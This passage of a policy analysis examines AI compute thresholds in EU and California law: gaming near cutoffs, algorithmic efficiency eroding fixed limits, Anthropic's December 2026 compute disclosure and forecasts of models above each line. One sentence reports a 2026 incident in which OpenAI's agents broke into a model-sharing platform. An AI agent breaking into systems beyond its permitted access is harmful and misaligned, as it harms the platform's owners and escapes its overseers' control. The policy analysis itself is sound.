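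Japan's fuel-economy rules offer a closer parallel, because they depend on a quantity other than the one the government wants to control. The target for each car falls in steps as the car gets heavier, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding weight, which makes the car burn more fuel. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014), Ito and Sallee examined every new model sold between 2001 and 2013 and found more than twice as many exactly at the weight cutoffs as at nearby weights. They estimate that manufacturers added an average of 110 kilograms to 10 percent of vehicles in response to the rules, and that the resulting danger to other road users costs about $1 billion a year.

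The government introduced a new schedule with different weight cutoffs in 2009, and the clusters moved to them. This is strong evidence of a deliberate response to the cutoffs, since a preference for particular weights would not have changed with the schedule. It also shows that changing a threshold may shift the clustering without reducing it.

A carmaker that added weight to its vehicles worked against the purpose of the rule, but a developer that trains with less compute gives up a little capability, which is at least a change in the direction lawmakers intended.

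Nvidia responded in the same way to US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, nearly the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a similar variant of the H100. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and set new limits on computing power that covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, to fit under those limits. In April 2025 the government began to require a license for the H20 as well.

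Nvidia presented the A800 as a product that met the government's test, so there is no need to infer its intent from a statistical pattern. But crossing the line would have cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets, which is a far stronger incentive than having to write a safety report. Although the case shows what a capable engineering company can do when the stakes are high, it is weak evidence of what one would do to save a few million dollars.

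Some thresholds seem to have little effect on firms' size. Ito and Sallee cite a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small polluters in regulated counties. It found that firms moved to unregulated counties but found no evidence that they changed their size. But Ito and Sallee also cite research that found livestock farms shrinking to stay under a federal limit, and suggestive evidence that companies did the same to avoid securities rules.

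### Whether roundness mattered

People can stop just short of a threshold only if it is sharp and they know where it is. The Japanese case suggests that it does not have to be round. Most steps in the new schedule were about 120 kilograms wide, so most of the cutoffs could not fall on multiples of 100, but carmakers still targeted them.

Pakistan's tax cutoffs were round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem had to separate the appeal of a round number from the appeal of the tax saving. Almost 60 percent of self-employed taxpayers reported their income in exact thousands, and reported incomes clustered conspicuously at 250,000 rupees, where no tax rate changed. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to poor record-keeping, since a person without payslips has to estimate and tends to pick a round figure. Reported incomes would therefore cluster at a round-number cutoff even if it had no effect on tax.

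To account for rounding, they examined people who did not report exact thousands and found that this group also bunched below every cutoff. For the whole population, they used round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000, to estimate how much of the bunching at each cutoff was due to rounding. A substantial excess remained after they subtracted that estimate.

The French and American cases do not settle whether a threshold's roundness affects how often people stop just below it. The French threshold of 50 employees is round, but the study has no comparable threshold at 47 or 53. The American limit of 600 gigabytes per second is also round, but it matched the speed of a chip already on sale, which may be why the department chose it.

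Roundness thus seems to matter more to researchers than to the companies they study. In training compute, a round number could even encourage companies to exceed it. Baseball players try to finish the season with a batting average above .300, and a company might similarly like to announce that its model had passed 10^26 operations. Nobody has measured whether companies find such a milestone appealing.

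### What is known about training runs

Warnings that developers will game compute thresholds are common. Brookings reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53, which could lead companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, warns that developers "may deliberately optimize AI models to stay below these limits". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, but argues that developers of the most advanced models can't easily cut compute without losing capability. None of the three sources identifies a company that has done any of this.

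No published study seems to test for clustering near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and such a test would be hard with so few models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports estimates from April 2025 that about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 operations and two had used more than 10^26. Brookings later stated that no current model exceeded 10^26, which those estimates contradict. If the 28 models between the two thresholds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two would fall between 1 and 1.2 times the European threshold of 10^25, and about five between 1 and 1.5 times. If developers had kept two models just below that threshold instead of just above it, nobody could have distinguished the result from chance.

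The method also needs a smooth curve to show what would have happened without the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* used a database of about 450 models and found that no standard curve clearly fitted the distribution of their training compute. The database includes only notable models, such as those that set records, cost more than $1 million to train or attract over a million monthly users. Models well behind the frontier are less likely to qualify, so the sample is thinnest among the smaller models a researcher would need for comparison.

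Errors in the estimates also make a bulge below the line harder to see. In the French study, Garicano and colleagues had to allow for the gap between the number of workers in the tax records and the number that each labor law counts. In their two simulated distributions, the bulge below 50 workers is easy to see when the typical error is about 16 percent, but almost impossible to find by eye when it is about 65 percent.

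Estimates of training compute can easily be that far off. The two standard methods often disagree, and even a developer's own figure depends on what it assumes about chip utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses measured utilization rates for each stage of training and puts the total for the largest model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Assuming 30 percent utilization throughout would have given less than half that total.

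The Thomson model used less than a twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold, so its developers could publish a detailed breakdown to show that the strictest duties did not apply. Companies closer to the frontier usually keep their totals private. Public compute figures may therefore be most precise for the models that the threshold is least likely to affect.

Official figures would be better, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the European, American and British approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. If a developer understated its total to stay below the line, the records would list its model as an ordinary small one. The model would add to the apparent cluster, but the records would not show how large the training run had really been.

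The European Commission is probably in the best position to run a test, because it can obtain compute totals from many providers on both sides of the line. It could check whether models became unusually common just below 10^25 after the duties took effect in August 2025. It could also look just below 10^24, where no AI law in force sets a threshold, much as Kleven and Waseem looked at 250,000 rupees. An excess below both figures would suggest that engineers like round budgets, while an excess below 10^25 alone would suggest a response to the law.

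One model just below the threshold proves nothing about its developer's motives. The company may have run out of money, chips or good data, or it may have chosen round numbers for its design. An engineer who had never heard of the AI Act might well pick 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which put a model just under the European line. Better evidence of intent would be an internal plan for a larger run that the company cut after taking legal advice.

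The threshold also may not have deterred the largest developers. After the EU agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, companies continued to release models above it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used almost four times that amount. This evidence is weak, because the duties were still more than a year away and older models received extra time to comply. Still, it suggests that additional compute was worth much more to frontier companies than any expected cost of compliance.

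### How the law can reduce the incentive

The EU's main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25, which means a developer that stops at the line may still face the duties. Suppose the duties cost $10 million, a run at the threshold costs $100 million, and the developer expects a 50% chance of designation. Stopping is then worth only $5 million, and the largest run the developer would hold back to the threshold falls from about 1.5 times the threshold to about 1.3 times. The deterrent works only if developers think designation is likely, and even a designated provider gains time before its duties begin.

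California cannot designate individual models, but some of its duties apply to the company. A frontier developer must still be truthful about catastrophic risk and must not punish whistleblowers, even if its next model is below the threshold. This protection is only partial, because the developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model. Still, a company that has already set up its reporting system has little to gain by keeping its next model below the threshold.

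*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* relays proposals for regulators to monitor runs below the threshold for signs of circumvention, and to combine compute with other criteria, such as benchmark results or cost. Monitoring would make misreporting riskier, but it would not affect a developer that trains a smaller model and reports it honestly. Additional criteria make the boundary harder for developers to target, but they also reduce the certainty that a single number gives companies far from it.

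A legislature could also spread the duties over several thresholds. If a $10 million burden were split equally among five widely spaced thresholds, the lowest set at a run that costs $100 million, no part would give a developer reason to shrink a run planned at more than about 1.2 times that part's threshold. Each extra threshold would bring its own disputes about how to count compute. SB 53 already divides its duties by company revenue, which lowers the cost of crossing 10^26 for smaller companies but creates another notch at the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes that notch harder to avoid.

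## How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

A legal threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year because researchers find better model designs, choose training data more carefully and waste less computation. A model with a particular ability can therefore fall below a threshold that it would once have exceeded, even if no developer is trying to avoid the law.

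### The erosion formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Suppose it improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what g^t × C operations would have achieved at the start. This larger figure is the run's effective compute:

effective compute = C × g^t

A capability that needed C operations at the start therefore needs only C / g^t after t years. At g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes a twenty-seventh as many three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

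The required compute has fallen by a full power of ten when g^t = 10, which happens after 1 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute needed after 1 year, starting from 10^26 | After 3 years | Time to lose one power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |

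The American threshold is ten times the European one, so the last column also shows how long the compute needed for a given capability takes to fall from the American threshold to the European one.

How much a fall in required compute weakens a threshold depends on the law's purpose. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations. At g = 3, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 3.6 × 10^23, far below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. But the Act's strictest class is for models comparable to the most advanced ones, and GPT-4 is no longer close to those, so missing models that only match it matters little to the Act's purpose. The 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 had a different purpose. Senator Wiener defended it as a way to exclude models that could not cause critical harm. A model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models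 appear, unless defences have improved. A threshold meant to catch such models therefore becomes less effective as the required compute falls.

### Estimates from past models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), gives the best-known historical estimate of g. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that included the date. Larger models and more data explained part of the improvement, and Ho and colleagues attributed the part that only the date could explain to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

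If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls each year by a factor of g = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The ends of the interval give 5.3 and 1.8. On the central estimate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, but the interval runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25. The historical record therefore isn't precise enough to show whether a model with that capability would still be above the European line of 10^25.

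That uncertainty is also the main objection to defining a threshold in effective compute, even though doing so would in principle stop the erosion. After three years, two analysts using opposite ends of the interval would disagree about a model's effective compute by a factor of about 25. The line would no longer be sharp unless the legislature fixed a value of g by law and accepted that it might be wrong.

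Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began training models to reason on a large scale. They found that growth in compute contributed more to performance over the period they studied than better algorithms did.

### Gains that grow with scale

The earlier work implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the published literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, the gains multiply to less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

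Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that the older design's loss falls in proportion to C^−a and the newer one's to C^−b, where b is larger than a. Suppose also that the two perform equally at some small amount of compute, and measure C in multiples of that amount. To match the newer design at C, the older one needs C^(b/a), so the newer design's advantage is

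C^(b/a − 1)

If b/a were 1.1 (an invented value), the newer design would be about 3 times as efficient at 100,000 times the starting amount, and 10 times as efficient at 10 billion times that amount. When they include such effects, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year.

Small experiments can thus understate the gain from better algorithms for a run near a legal threshold. The erosion formula, by contrast, can overstate the gain, because it assumes that the gain stays the same as the run shrinks. If the gain depends on scale, some of it disappears when a developer uses less compute to reproduce an old capability.

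Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how much an estimate of efficiency gains depends on the comparison used. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead ran its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, and the result matched what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain would be 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains rest on the first kind of comparison.

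A regulator worried about erosion needs a third measure: how little compute the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model. If the gain in Davidson's example kept shrinking at the same rate below 10^25, they would need about 4.8 × 10^24, a gain of only 2.1-fold. The same algorithms would then erode a threshold by a factor of ten in 1.9 years on the first measure and in 3.2 years on the third.

### Matching an old model and beating the best one

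Estimates of g also disagree because some describe how little compute developers need to match an old capability, and others describe how efficiently they can improve on the best one. Matching is easier because a developer reproducing last year's best model knows it can be done, may have read how others did it, and can sometimes train on that model's answers. The compute needed for an old capability can therefore fall quickly even while the leading companies need ever larger training runs to set new records.

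One way to study matching is to put models from different years on a common scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that every model has a single capability number, like a chess rating, and that every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve converts slope × (capability − difficulty) into a predicted score between 0 and 100 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Researchers can then estimate how much training compute it took to reach a given capability in different years. The resulting estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Part of the difference may arise because benchmarks test skills, such as coding and mathematics, that developers deliberately train for.

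In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI systems doing AI research and separates capability gains, which let the systems take on more of the research tasks, from efficiency gains, which let them use the same compute to do more of the tasks they can already perform. In this model, neither can make up for a lack of the other. When Tadepalli simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour, the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. His efficiency rate describes research output per unit of compute, so it can't be used directly in the erosion formula, but the uncertainty about it suggests how poorly outsiders can measure progress at the frontier.

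In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until around February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up was 4 to 10 times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and scores on capability tests did not speed up as much.

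Loss can fall because a company used better algorithms, more compute or both, and the loss figures alone can't separate them. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that g became seven times larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from METR who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration came from efficiency. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, an online forum, Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 give about three times the effective compute. That would fit the historical range, but it is one observer's reading of incomplete data.

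### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these measures of pretraining leave out what happens afterwards. Reinforcement learning can change what a model can do while the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the point with OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives these values:

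| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored 12 points below o3, which had much more training in reasoning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

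The EU and California both include reinforcement learning in a model's total, so the compute behind these gains is still counted. The gains weaken a threshold by changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces. If a further 20 percent of compute, spent in the right way, brings a larger improvement than doubling the pretraining compute, then two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability.

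Developers began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale in 2024, and overall progress seems to have sped up around then. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

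It is uncertain whether such a jump can be repeated. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page on LessWrong, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both were fairly steady before and after. On this reading, each company got a single boost when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, calculating g across the years of the boost and projecting it forward would overestimate how fast a threshold will erode. The competing explanation for Anthropic's later acceleration is that AI systems now help with the research, in which case the acceleration could continue.

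A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute when people run it, and no law described here counts that computation toward the training total. A reasoning model generates long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The earlier hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14. If the model first generates 9,500 tokens of reasoning, the total rises twentyfold, to 2 × 10^15. It would take five billion such answers to use 10^25 operations, but a user with one difficult problem needs only a few.

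*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would match the gains from techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason in steps and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. The gains applied to particular tasks, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their models, so these figures can't be multiplied by those for better pretraining. But they show that a regulator who knows exactly how much compute was used to train a model may still misjudge what a determined user can do with it.

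### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used considerably less. In a further post he clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

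The claim became broader as people repeated it. backslashN described it as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26, and a heading in 机器之心's report makes the same change. Nesov went back to the original post, which is about most of the models released in 2026 and says that these include some frontier models. Anthropic's strongest models could still all be above 10^26.

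According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish argued that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He wanted rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He also said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so it is unclear how he knew whether OpenAI's models were below the threshold.

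He did not name the models that were below the line. Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, used less than 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. He had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 and now thinks they may have used a quarter of that. Such a large correction to a careful outside estimate is a reason to distrust any list of models above 10^26 based on estimates of this kind.

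McCandlish did not give totals either. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, and only the first is above the European threshold of 10^25. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expected to bring more Claude models under regulation and perhaps affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Some of the models he had in mind must therefore fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

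Third, McCandlish did not fully explain what he counted. His figure includes reinforcement learning, which brings it closer to California's definition, but he did not say whether it covers synthetic data, discarded samples or the training of an earlier model that a new one builds on. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If it did, the European guidelines would leave out the compute used to train that larger model, and Anthropic's own count may do the same. A total below 10^26 would then be correct but understate the compute that the model's abilities depend on.

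Under SB 53, even if Anthropic counts as a frontier developer because of its larger models, it does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the compute threshold, however capable that model is. For those models, the public depends on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

### Kaplan's paper of the same day

Kaplan's paper repeats the disclosure for a different argument. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. They fall from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. An unreleased model of November 2026 reached 0.225.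 The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. He also went further than McCandlish, forecasting that as AI research becomes more productive, even a developer that does not limit its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations. If he is right, the strongest model in the world could eventually fall below a 10^26 threshold.

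Loss has its own weaknesses as a regulatory measure. Kaplan objects partly because it ignores reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let through o3, the more capable model. He also thinks developers could easily game it by changing how a run ends or using a different training objective, so that the loss looks worse but the product is just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by doing this, whereas training a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold sacrifices some capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists what Kaplan would prefer: a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but none is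 available before a run begins, when a regulator needs a first filter.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, or roughly 1 percent of that. Much of the rest presumably pays for serving customers, but a threshold for single training runs covers very little of what the company does with its chips.

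### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the general case against fixed thresholds well before this disclosure, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She proposed that regulators should at least update any threshold as the field changes, and should combine compute with other indicators of risk.

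Part of her evidence is that small newer models often beat large older ones. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it seven months later, has 8 billion. The gap is smaller in training compute, the measure that the laws use. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the standard formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama had about a twenty-second of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a large gain for seven months, although one pair of models from different companies is weak evidence of the usual rate.

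Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the most capable models at any given time still tend to be the ones that used the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better algorithms let more developers reach an old capability, but they also let the biggest spenders reach new ones. Suppose one company can use 10^26 operations and another 10^24, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years, both have nine times the effective compute, and the first still has a hundred times as much as the second. The company with more compute will normally discover dangerous abilities first, so a regulator who watches the largest runs will get an early warning.

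This is a good argument for using compute to rank models, but a fixed threshold must also be set at the right absolute level. The largest run of the year could be the most dangerous and still be below 10^26. The argument also depends on the leading company keeping its methods to itself or sharing them equally with everyone, and on it putting its extra compute into larger runs. Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on the second assumption.

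McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence for Hooker's view on the level of the threshold. Outside estimates from April 2025 already put two public models above 10^26. If a Claude model released in 2026 pushed the frontier with less compute than that, it surpassed those older models. In that case, better algorithms had by then weakened the 10^26 threshold as the erosion formula predicts, even at the frontier, where gains are hardest to get. The disclosure is weaker evidence against the European threshold of 10^25, because it doesn't show that any frontier model was below that line.

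The disclosure weakens the claim about ranking much less. If Nesov's guess that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations is right, Anthropic's strongest models would also be the ones trained with the most compute. Kaplan's paper also gives the defenders some support. 机器之心 reports that four recent Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, are built on successively larger and stronger pretrained models. Within one company and one generation, then, larger models still seem to be stronger. The ranking breaks down in comparisons between generations, or between models with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

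The same distinction matters for proposals to verify international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN feared that the disclosure was very bad news for these proposals, since unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to train dangerous models. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he guesses, and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. That reassurance is temporary, because another threefold gain would lower the figure to about 3 × 10^25, and a threshold at 10^26 would no longer cover a model that matched Fable 5.

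Kaplan's forecast is the more serious challenge to the reply, because it implies that a company could lead the field indefinitely without a run above the threshold. It is still a forecast, though, and his remarks about experiments suggest how the defenders could be partly right. A company may need enormous amounts of compute to discover the methods that make its final run small. The most capable developers would then still be the ones with the most compute in total, and a law based only on the size of each run would measure the wrong quantity.

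## More models over the line, and attempts to move it

Better algorithms let capable models fall below a fixed threshold, but growing budgets push more models above it. When the EU agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, only about four released models had used that much compute, by later estimates. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. A threshold meant for the few most advanced models can therefore end up covering dozens. Since 2025, governments and companies have argued over whether to raise, lower or keep the thresholds.

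### Why the count accelerates

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute companies use to train and run AI models. They estimated that this total grows 6.3-fold a year based on past training runs, or 3.4-fold based on chip supply and spending. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced a median of 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

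They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, each tenfold band of model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the band below it (the range was 8 to 12.6 times). Since each model in the higher band also uses about ten times as much compute, every band should contain about the same number of models.

This regularity explains most of the forecast. In the median result, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. If each lower tenfold band also gains 15 a year, and the largest run grows about fourfold a year (0.6 of a power of ten), the yearly number of new models above a fixed line rises by about nine each year (15 × 0.6). The published medians for 10^25 are close to this: 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

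| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the running total of models above each line, with 90 percent ranges from 1,000 simulations. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows what share of a year's training compute the largest run will use. Kumar and Manning let that share vary from about 5 to 50 percent. They checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within its ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because they had used data from the same years to build the model.

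Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Based on spending on the largest training run, it expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median forecast was 235 models, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The two forecasts agree well for the end of 2026, but they are not independent, because both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

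Both forecasts count models differently from how a law would. The totals include old models that few people still use and models released only in China, which the EU and California may have no power to regulate. They leave out modified versions that a law might treat as new models. The number of companies with duties is also smaller than the number of models, because a few developers release most of the largest models.

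### The count so far

Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, as its 33 models had already reached the bottom of their range for the end of that year. Epoch AI also named 22 models that were probably below 10^25 but that it couldn't rule out, so the true count could have been as high as 55.

Many of the entries are uncertain. For some models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The entry for Inflection-2.5 depended on judgement. Its developer said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 comes to 8.4 × 10^24, below the European line. Epoch AI nevertheless listed it at 10^25, because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much.

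Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but called the Opus 4 figure speculative and thought the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

The forecasts for 10^26 may prove too high. Both assume that developers put much of their growing compute into ever larger training runs for released models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish disclosed in December, at least one leading developer has done this less than the forecasts imply.

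### Too many models and too few

A single compute threshold can cover models that no longer matter much and miss others that do. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, used 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Suppose another company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations in December 2026. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, that is equivalent to about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in early 2024, or some 16 times as many as Mistral Large used. But the AI Act would presume that only Mistral Large has high-impact capabilities.

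No change to the threshold would correct both errors. Raising it would exclude Mistral Large but miss more of the efficient new models. Lowering it would catch the new model along with many weaker ones. By Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it from 77 to 24. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would catch about 50, if the models between 10^25 and 10^26 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

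### Who can move each line

In the EU, the Commission can move the line without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise a line meant for a few leading models, while better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three.

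California's legislature kept the decision over updating SB 53's definition of a "large developer" for itself. It removed a power from the Attorney General that was meant to keep the definition up to date with technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology must still advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature is free to ignore the advice. The department has to consider the thresholds in federal rules and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

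The vetoed SB 1047 took a third approach. In the version in AGORA, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, and the original definition would have stayed in force until it did.

SB 53's drafters expected to revisit its scope. One of the law's findings, which AGORA reproduces, is that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

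### Pressure to raise the European line

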